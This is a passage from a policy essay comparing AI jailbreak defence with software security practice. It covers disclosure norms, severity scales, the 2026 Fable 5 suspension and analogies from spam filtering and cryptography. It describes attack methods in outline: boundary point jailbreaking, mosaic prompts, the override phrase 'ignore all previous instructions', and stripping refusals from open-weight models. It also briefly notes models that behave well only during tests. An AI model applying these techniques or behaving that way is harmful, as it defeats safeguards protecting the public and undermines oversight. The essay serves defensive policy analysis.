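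*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the agent to write its actions in a restricted version of the programming language Scala. Secret documents come in a wrapper, and the compiler rejects any program that could send their contents somewhere unauthorised. This works even if the AI model writes programs designed to leak them, provided that the compiler and the surrounding software are correct. As in Rust, the compiler enforces the rule before the program runs.

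In both cases, the rule concerns something software can observe, such as the order of two actions or the destination of a file. Odersky and colleagues chose this approach partly because precise specifications of everything an agent should do are often unavailable or impractical. A guarantee against misuse would need much more, because the world model would have to predict what a person will do with an answer, the specification would have to define how much help with a weapon is too much, and the verifier would have to cover every possible prompt.

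Bengio and colleagues have since proposed a design that relies less on formal definitions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world and estimate probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail by blocking another system's action if it estimates that the chance of harm is too high. Developers might then be able to describe the harm in ordinary language. But an attacker could look for prompts on which the estimate is wrong, as with today's classifiers.

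### What a specification of harm would have to include

Memory safety is a precise property of code. If a program has space for an eight-character name and writes a ninth character into memory reserved for something else, it has made an error, regardless of who typed the name or why. A compiler can prevent this without any information about the user.

Whether an answer helps someone do harm depends on facts outside the text. One is intent, since the same exploit can test a company's own server or break into somebody else's. Another is context, since each part of a mosaic prompt looks harmless on its own. A third is what the user already knows. Suppose building a weapon takes six steps, and an answer raises the chance of completing the last one from 10% to 90%. For an expert who is certain to complete the other five, the overall chance rises from 10% to 90%. For a novice with a 10% chance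 at each of the other five, it rises from one in a million to nine in a million. The answer adds 100,000 times as much risk for the expert, but a rule based only on the text can't treat the two cases differently because the wording is identical.

Supporters of narrow specifications can reply that a rule does not have to capture harm exactly. Rust rejects some harmless programs, and programmers accept this because the rule is precise and most useful programs can satisfy it. A safeguard could work the same way if some easily checked property covered nearly all catastrophic cases and little else. The user's intent might not matter for the most dangerous material, because hardly anyone has a good reason to get it from a public chatbot.

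Biology is the most promising field for such a change. Whether a protein comes from a virus that infects humans is close to a factual question, and Maiwald and colleagues answered it for an entire training set using a public database and some manual corrections. Companies that make DNA to order can similarly compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes 542 questions that biologists with doctorates sorted into three tiers. SecureBio thinks AI models should restrict the first tier, a narrow set of the highest-risk topics, and make the second available to verified researchers and the third to everyone.

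A list of topics is still much less precise than a list of sequences. Experts can sort 542 questions by hand, but a deployed model needs a classifier to extend their judgements to every possible question, and the classifier will make mistakes. In SecureBio's repeated tests, one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the benign questions, those the experts thought everyone should be able to ask, in October 2026 and about 57% in early November. An attacker can also build a mosaic prompt from questions in the permitted tiers.

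Precise rules therefore seem most feasible where the dangerous thing is a genetic sequence or an order for physical goods, and least feasible where it is an explanation in ordinary language. Hacking has no obvious equivalent of a short list of pathogens. A rule could forbid ransomware by name, but ordinary backup software contains most of the same components, such as code that encrypts files or copies them to another computer.

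## Repair, disclosure and severity ratings

No redesign has yet eliminated jailbreaks, so developers have to repair their safeguards as people find ways through them. Software makers have had the same problem with security flaws for decades, and they rely on shared institutions for reporting, naming and ranking flaws and for delivering fixes.

### How the software industry handles flaws

The oldest of these institutions is the coordination centre now known as CERT/CC. The US Defense Department's research agency set it up at Carnegie Mellon University in response to the Morris worm, within weeks of the outbreak in 1988. People report flaws to the centre, which arranges fixes with every affected company and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*).

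In the early years, companies often left reported flaws unfixed for a long time while the public knew nothing. In 1993 impatient researchers started Bugtraq, a mailing list where they published full details. This put pressure on companies, but it also informed attackers. The compromise that followed was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline, whichever comes first. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90.

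Until 1999, two security products could list the same flaw under different names. MITRE then started the CVE list, which gives each publicly known flaw a number. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is Log4Shell, a flaw in a free library that many Java programs use to keep logs. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, the flaw lets attackers run almost any code on an affected system, and an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. The CVE list depends on US government funding, which nearly ran out in April 2025.

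The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), introduced in 2005, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Log4Shell, for example, scores 10. Whoever scores a flaw answers set questions, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether the victim has to do anything. The version released in 2023 allows about 15 million combinations of answers. According to a copy of its user guide posted by CISO2CISO (2023), the designers sorted these combinations into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and used their comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe. They then spread the scores along the ranking, with 7.0 to 8.9 counting as high and 9.0 to 10.0 as critical. The scores are therefore based on structured expert opinion rather than measured harm.

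The security newsletter post *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (Resilient Cyber, 2026) criticises how organisations have used CVSS scores. A severity score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the vulnerable machine. The post cites research in which choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A newer system, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days, and can give the same coverage of risk for about an eighth of the work. CISA has since stopped basing the US government's repair deadlines on CVSS.

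Bug bounties pay people for reporting flaws. Netscape offered an early one for its browser in 1995, and Katie Moussouris, who later commented on the Fable 5 case, built Microsoft's first. A bounty gives the finder an alternative to selling to a broker. However, Apple's top standard reward of $2 million is a tenth of the highest price a broker advertised for a phone exploit in 2025.

A fix helps only people who install it. WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Automatic updates shorten the delay between a fix's release and its installation. In a 2009 study, Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei found that 97% of Chrome users had a new version within three weeks, because the browser updated itself without asking. The figure for Opera, whose users had to install each version themselves, was 24%.

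### Whether repair uses up the supply of flaws

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing flaws makes software safer. Fixing a flaw helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Publishing the fix does immediate harm, because attackers learn about the flaw while many users are still unprotected. If a product has so many flaws that fixing some hardly reduces the number left, the harm could exceed the benefit. Rescorla examined public records of flaws in several operating systems and found no clear evidence that people discovered fewer flaws as the products aged.

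Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter had better data for *Milk or Wine* (2006), which asked whether software improves with age. They studied 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security work, over seven and a half years, and traced each of 140 reported vulnerabilities to the version that introduced it. About 62% were already in the code when the study period began. People reported these old flaws less often over time, so repair was reducing the number left, but slowly. Their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

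The value of each repair depends on whether flaws are sparse or dense, a question the security expert Dan Geer raised in 2014. Suppose an attacker secretly knows one flaw in a product, and defenders find and fix ten at random. If the product has 20 flaws, there is a 50% chance that they fixed the attacker's. If it has 10,000, the chance is 0.1%.

Researchers have tried to estimate the density of flaws by measuring how often two people find the same one. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15% to 20%, using records from browsers and other widely used software. By either estimate, an attacker can expect to keep most secret flaws for at least a year. Repair is still worthwhile,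 but it only slowly removes the flaws a particular attacker holds.

The evidence is mixed on whether fixing jailbreaks leaves fewer to find. FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, so blocking any one of them would have made little difference. The same search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI's experts kept finding new ones while OpenAI was fixing those they had reported. Repair seems to eliminate published techniques much faster than it reduces the number of new ones a skilled attacker can invent.

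OpenBSD's flaws also became rarer partly because its programmers left most of the old code unchanged, and 61% of the final version dated from before the study. AI developers, however, replace their main models every few months. They can keep their classifiers and training examples, but each new model may respond differently to known jailbreaks.

### How developers repair a jailbreak

To repair a jailbreak, a developer can collect examples of it, generate variations and retrain a classifier to recognise them. The classifier runs on the developer's servers, so the repair protects every conversation as soon as it goes live. Users do not have to install anything, and attackers cannot keep using the old version. This removes much of Rescorla's objection, because no unpatched customers are left to attack.

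Retraining a classifier is a less exact repair than a good software patch. Adding a missing length check stops every overlong input at that point in the program, whereas a classifier learns from examples and may miss a version of the same trick that looks different. Software patches sometimes miss variants too. Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero reported that at least nine of the 18 zero-days found in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that had already been patched. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are fairly optimistic about repairing AI safeguards, and write that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

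Attackers can automate the search for variants. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, outlines a method called boundary point jailbreaking, which AISI published in February 2026. Normally, a model that refuses every attempt gives an attacker no sign of which came closest. The method gets around this by randomly distorting the requests so that some pass, and using the share that pass as a score to improve the attack. If the developer blocks the resulting attack, the attacker can run the search again. But the search produces many failed attempts, which a developer that monitors accounts may notice.

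Each repair can also inconvenience users who have nothing to do with the jailbreak. If people send a model ten million coding requests a day and a new classifier wrongly blocks one more in every thousand, it interrupts 10,000 more requests daily. The interruptions continue even if nobody tries the jailbreak again. A software patch seldom takes useful functions away from legitimate users in this way.

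### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can publish a version with better safeguards but cannot repair or withdraw the old copies, or make anyone switch. Phone owners have a reason to install security updates because they are the potential victims, but someone who uses an open-weight model to plan a crime prefers the version with weaker safeguards.

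Developers do not always fix known problems in the next version. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose Chinese developer publishes its models' parameters. Low-skill attackers got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every field tested, including chemical and biological weapons. A jailbreak published for the previous model worked unchanged. A fix would have protected only the version on the company's own servers, because people who run a model themselves can train it to stop refusing.

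This limits what faster repair can achieve for AI as a whole. China has embraced open-weight models, and researchers say this is narrowing its gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The better these models become, the more an attacker can do without defeating a developer's latest classifier.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

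In June 2026 a disagreement about one jailbreak took a leading AI model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. According to PBS, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials.

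Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. A formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. CNAS describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

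The two sides gave different accounts of the talks. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, and that the government then reluctantly imposed the controls (Fortune, 2026). In NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, a senior official calls the controls "a last resort". Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

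On the day of the order, Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws. The company said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of new leading models.

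Part of the dispute was about what counts as a jailbreak. The Washington Examiner, citing Politico, reported that Amodei had told officials in three phone calls that the bypass did not qualify, because it did not let anyone use the model without its safeguards. The officials were unconvinced. Both positions are understandable, because the model had done something its safeguards should have stopped but had not necessarily given anyone a dangerous ability.

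Anthropic later tested the second point and reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Although Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, this is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they did not already have. It is weaker evidence about what more determined attackers might have achieved with the technique. Officials had some reason to worry about that, since the underlying model was better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws.

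Talks on Monday 15 June ended with the controls still in place. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* reports that, according to three people briefed on the talks, the administration still believed some of the model's guardrails could be disabled. That was almost certainly true, as it probably is of every other public model. If officials had insisted that Anthropic block every jailbreak before the model could return, they would have been asking for worst-case security, which no developer of a general-purpose model can currently provide.

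While the model was still offline, the think tank CNAS argued that the government needed a standing process for such cases. It proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, and the National Security Agency should reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and judge its severity. The government could then choose a proportionate response, from asking for a patch to cutting off public access. Trying Amazon's technique on other models before the order would have largely settled the main point in dispute.

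The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique. Anthropic also says that the government's own experts at CAISI tested both the repaired safeguards and those in place when the government suspended the model, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

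The settlement gave the government a continuing role. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and collaborate on future releases. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce". Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to the government's request to release GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at first, but said this should not become the long-term default.

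### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The parties to the Fable 5 dispute had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

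An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest score is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
2. Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
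3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A published jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if the developer cannot fix the problem soon. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

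A CVSS score describes how much damage a flaw can do, whereas a CJS level describes how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic illustrates the difference with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that led an AI model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious because it gave attackers something new. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero. The flaw's CVSS score would still be 10.

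On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain would be zero or close to it, since weaker models produced the same results. The scale therefore supports the company's side of its recent argument with the government. That does not make the criterion wrong, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have does not warrant an emergency response. But measuring each jailbreak against existing tools can hide growth in the total danger. If many models learn to write dangerous exploits and all are easy to jailbreak, each new jailbreak will score low because the others are available. Someone therefore also has to track how dangerous the available tools have become.

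CNAS proposed a different set of axes, and 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a third system, a score from 0 to 10 that a bug-bounty programme uses. The three overlap only partly:

| What the assessor considers | CJS | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous or new the output is | Capability gain | Unlocks | Dangerousness of outputs |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality | Flexibility across subjects |
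| Whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks | – | Depth | – |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponisation | – | – |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | – |
| How many models and companies it affects | – | – | Breadth of impact |

Depth, meaning how many harmful steps a jailbreak can get a model to carry out, seems a significant omission from the CJS axes. AISI needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions, but about two more days before it could sometimes make the model carry out several harmful steps. A serious attack needs many steps. The number of affected companies also matters, because a jailbreak that works on every leading model leaves users and governments with no safe alternative while developers fix their models.

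Resilient Cyber would have the scale account for where the model runs. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. Few organisations adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances, and the newsletter expects few to adjust jailbreak scores either. It would also prefer an outside body to maintain the scale, because people will doubt the credibility of companies that grade their own models. It suggests OWASP, a nonprofit developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project.

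The industry has instead moved towards a scale of its own. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit supported by AI companies, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November 2026, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three CJS axes. The Forum's backing could bring in OpenAI and Meta, but companies would still control the scale used to grade jailbreaks of their own models.

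### Non-disclosure terms and self-grading

A severity scale is of little use if people can't safely report jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argue that most developers provide no proper way to report them. FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments, so Gleave knows the reporting channels well but also has a stake in how they change.

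They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and similar weapons, but researchers have to be accepted to take part. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their findings to the company, which grades the submissions against criteria that participants cannot see. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers and findings. Anthropic's terms prevent participants from discussing jailbreaks without its agreement, even after it has fixed them.

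Moussouris asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Secrecy is useful because a working jailbreak can help someone build a weapon until the developer blocks it. But these agreements have no end date, whereas coordinated disclosure in software normally keeps details secret for a few months. It is also unclear whether the agreements allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

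Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to developers grading the severity of flaws in their own models. Companies like to report that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. They may be reluctant to record it at all, because a written report could later help a victim prove negligence in a lawsuit. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

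Google defends leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme by saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could flag a single bad answer but not describe a technique, and that they had no guarantee anyone would act. They also dispute that repairs must take long, and Anthropic's new classifier, ready in less than three weeks, supports their view.

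After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic loosened its disclosure rules for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can now report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and may warn other developers. The programme pays nothing, and Anthropic's stricter terms still apply to jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. Anthropic may instead consider details about biological weapons more dangerous to release, even after a repair, but that would justify withholding the dangerous answers rather than the fact that a jailbreak existed.

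They propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Developers would publish their grading criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and publish figures on how long repairs take. CERT/CC has played roughly this role for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, though it still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

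Open-weight models would complicate any clearinghouse's work. A software embargo can end once the makers have released a patch, but if a jailbreak also works on a model that people have already downloaded, waiting will not make publication safe for that model. This may matter less than it seems, because anyone able to run such a model can usually remove its refusals without a jailbreak. The greater danger is that publication will help people attack a hosted model whose developer has ignored the warning.

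## How closely the two cases match

The argument's fifth premise, that software and AI safeguards are alike in the respects that matter, is only partly true. Developers who run a model on their own servers have some advantages that software makers lack, but they are defending a much vaguer property, and failure could be far worse. The precedent is also changing, because AI models have begun to find software flaws much faster than people can.

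### One case, many reference classes

John Venn, a nineteenth-century logician, considered the chance that a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis would live to 61. Suppose that 70% of fifty-year-old Englishmen live that long, but only 30% of people with tuberculosis do. The man belongs to both groups, so a forecaster could put his chance at 70% or 30%. The forecaster could look only at fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, but the man's job and home town may matter too. With enough details, the group shrinks to one man, and there are no statistics left to base a forecast on.

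Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects all the main accounts of probability, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency within a group. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which facts to take into account. Hájek proposed treating conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another, as basic. On this view, the history of software supports a forecast about jailbreaks only if jailbreaks count as a kind of software attack.

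Forecasters need a reason for the reference class they choose. A good reason is that the members of the class share whatever produced the outcome. Tuberculosis shortens lives, so a forecaster can predict a patient's lifespan better from the disease than from his nationality.

### Researchers who made the comparison

Williams-King and colleagues compared AI safety with computer security in January 2025 and drew six lessons. Three of them bear directly on jailbreaks and prompt injection:

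1. Defenders cannot win while a system mixes commands with data, as both C programs and prompts can. They should build a different environment instead.
2. Defenders cannot stay ahead while a new attack costs much less than a new defence. They have to invest heavily in advance to change that balance.
3. Security added to a finished system leaves gaps. On the internet, networks announce which addresses they can reach, and the original design has no way to check these announcements. A network can therefore divert other people's traffic by announcing a false route.

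The other lessons concern AI systems that misbehave without help from a user. For example, one might behave well only during tests, as some malware does.

Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers built "more principled defenses". They pointed out that jailbreaks were easy to create and that ordinary language gives attackers enormous freedom. By their account, the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" could override an application developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

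In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini (2024) drew on a neighbouring field to warn AI safety researchers. About ten years earlier, researchers had discovered that tiny changes to an image can make an image classifier, a program that learns to name what is in a picture, confidently wrong. In Carlini's example, a classifier recognises a cat, but after changes that a person can hardly see, it is 99% confident that the picture shows guacamole. To find such changes, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's confidence in the right answer, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers that confidence, and repeats.

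Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on this problem and made little progress. Carlini broke one defence, which had just appeared at a leading security conference, by changing a single character in its designers' own test code. The classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. The best defences seemed to improve steadily until 2020, then levelled off.

Carlini thought language models would be harder to defend in one way, because nobody can write a mathematical function that identifies every answer explaining how to build a bomb. Without one, nobody can reliably check whether a defence works. But text gives an attacker far fewer possible inputs than images do. Carlini also suspected that defending image classifiers was too hard a problem because attackers had complete access to the classifier. The record of image defences is therefore a better guide to open-weight models than to models that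 developers keep on their own servers.

In *Security Mindset*, elspood (2022) drew on more than twenty years of attacking and defending software. One client's website had a cross-site scripting flaw, which let attackers enter text that other visitors' browsers would run as code. The client blocked each example that elspood reported, and every year elspood found another. The right repair was to encode the text before displaying it, so that browsers would not treat it as code. But elspood thought the industry had needed many failed repairs before it understood the right one, so cataloguing attacks was useful even though blocking them one by one was not.

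In *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a discussion of the essay, a reader objected that a few people had known the right fix from the start. In reply, elspood said that even they took a while to define it precisely enough to cover every case. The essay is about giving advanced AI the right goals, and elspood feared that the first real failure there might be the last. Jailbreak researchers are better off in this respect because they already have thousands of examples to learn from.

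In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope (2023) argued against applying a security mindset to machine learning at all. Swapping neighbouring layers of a neural network leaves it working fairly well, whereas swapping two steps of an encryption method usually ruins it. Pope also pointed out that training has no adversary. A security method that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt, but nobody is searching for ways to defeat a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time.

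Pope accepted that people who use a finished model do attack it, so this second argument does not apply to jailbreaks. But Pope also argued that the model is not on the attacker's side and may learn to recognise and avoid manipulation, and this does apply. A C program cannot recognise manipulation. Still, AISI found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

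### The January 2025 prediction and the later record

Whether Williams-King and colleagues were right depends on what counts as winning. If attackers win whenever somebody eventually gets past the safeguards, the prediction has held, since AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, a more capable model, with new safeguards that AISI had already partly broken.

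But Williams-King and colleagues also wrote that sidestepping new defences becomes "very easy" when defenders have no principled mechanisms. That is no longer true of the best-defended models, which withstood FAR.AI's search of known techniques and took experts hours or days to break. Developers did this mainly with classifiers added to finished models, rather than the kind of redesign the paper recommended. The second lesson, about investing in advance to change the balance of effort between attackers and defenders, has therefore held up better than the prediction.

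The first lesson also held up well, though only for prompt injection. CaMeL, which appeared later in 2025, separates commands from data, as Williams-King and colleagues had called for.

### Six differences and their effect on the forecast

The table compares ordinary software flaws with jailbreaks.

| Feature | Software flaws | Jailbreaks | Outlook compared with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the property defended | Exact, for memory safety | Depends on intent and context | Worse for a lasting redesign |
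| Attacker's access | Usually a private copy of the program | The developer's servers, or a private copy of an open-weight model | Better on the developer's servers |
| Speed of repair | Users have to install the patch | Immediate on the developer's servers, impossible for downloaded copies | Better on the developer's servers |
| Reuse of an attack | Works on unpatched machines, sometimes for years | Works for anyone until the developer blocks it | Better if the developer notices |
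| Who bears the loss | Often the software's own users | Usually people outside the conversation | Worse, because customers have less reason to complain |
| Worst outcome | Usually lost money or data, or interrupted services | Mass deaths | Worse |

The difference in access is probably AI developers' largest advantage. Someone who buys a phone can try a million attacks on it at home without the manufacturer knowing. But an attacker who sends a million prompts to a company's servers leaves a record of each one, so the company can ban the account and train its classifiers on the failed attempts. A skilled attacker can still practise on an open-weight model first, and some techniques that work there will also work on the target.

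Fast repair stops further use of a jailbreak but, like a software patch, it cannot undo attacks that have already succeeded. Someone who obtained working instructions for a weapon before the repair can still pass them on to people who never use the model.

Who bears the loss affects how much developers spend on defence. Even when a company's own customers suffer, the penalty can be small. The retailer TJX had one of the largest data breaches in history, and elspood notes that its share price soon recovered. The victims of a jailbreak may not be customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. Governments can apply some of the pressure that customers do not, as the US government did when it took Fable 5 offline, but they may act on poor evidence.

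The rows affect different parts of the forecast, so a count of those for and against would be misleading. Better access and faster repair make it more likely that a developer can keep attacks difficult. They do little to make a lasting redesign more likely, because that depends on precision. The NCSC's warning that language models are inherently confusable is a further reason to doubt the prospect of one. The last row matters most to the claim that society can tolerate failures.

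### Spam, ciphers and copy protection

Jailbreak defence can be compared with spam filtering as well as with software security, because a spam filter also has to judge ordinary language from people who want to deceive it. Early filters looked for suspicious words, so spammers misspelled them. Statistical filters, which learn from examples of wanted and unwanted mail, became popular after 2002. Spam never stopped, but in 2015 Google said it made up less than 0.1% of the mail in the average Gmail inbox. Most people now find it a minor nuisance.

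Imperfect filters work against spam because spammers need to send enormous numbers of messages. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and measured how well its advertising worked. Almost 350 million messages for a fake pharmacy produced 28 sales, or one per 12.5 million messages. A filter that blocks nine tenths of such messages removes about nine tenths of the spammer's income. This suggests that imperfect classifiers could make mass-produced scams unprofitable. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a terrorist who needs only one good answer.

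Cryptography offers more hope. For centuries, people designed ciphers that seemed strong, and others broke them. In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that one method, the one-time pad, reveals nothing about a message except its length. It requires a random key that is as long as the message and never used again. Someone who intercepts five encrypted letters can't tell which five-letter word they stand for, because for every such word there is an equally likely key that would decrypt the letters to it. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined security for more practical methods, which use shorter keys. Roughly, seeing the encrypted message should not help an eavesdropper work out anything about its contents. Cryptographers could then prove that a method meets this definition, assuming that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve.

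Those proofs fail if someone finds a fast solution to the underlying problem, and they do not cover bugs in encryption software. But they replaced guesswork with a stated assumption. AI safeguards lack two things that made this possible: an exact definition of failure, and a key that separates the intended reader from everyone else. A nurse and a poisoner can send a public chatbot the same words. Identity checks supply something like a key, which is one reason they may help more than better filters.

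Copy protection has the most discouraging record. A DVD player had to contain the keys that unlocked the film, so the studios were giving those keys to the people they wanted to stop from copying it. In 1999 DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption, spread across the internet, and most of the people who used it didn't know how it worked. Once someone had copied a film, others could share the copy without breaking any encryption.

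An open-weight model is in much the same position. One skilled person can remove its refusals and publish the result for everyone. Game publishers still pay for copy protection they expect people to break, because many sales come soon after release and a delay of a few weeks can be worth the cost. Delaying access to a dangerous AI capability may also be worthwhile if defenders can use the time.

These classes fit different parts of the problem. Spam is a good comparison for large-scale scams, and copy protection for open-weight models. Software exploits are closer to a skilled attack on a company's servers, where the attacker needs only one way in but the defender can make getting in difficult. Carlini's field uses the most similar technology, and its failures are a reason to doubt that a trained classifier will ever withstand every attack. Trained filters did not provide worst-case security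 in any of these histories. Cryptographers came closest to providing it, and they started from a precise definition.

### AI systems that find software flaws

Software security may itself be entering a new period. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

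The most detailed results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a system in which engineers give a model one part of Firefox's code, tell it that the code contains a bug, and ask it to find the bug and build a test that triggers it. The system then runs the test, and a detector reports an error if the browser misuses its memory. If nothing happens, the engineers can ignore the model's claim. Earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false alarms to be practical.

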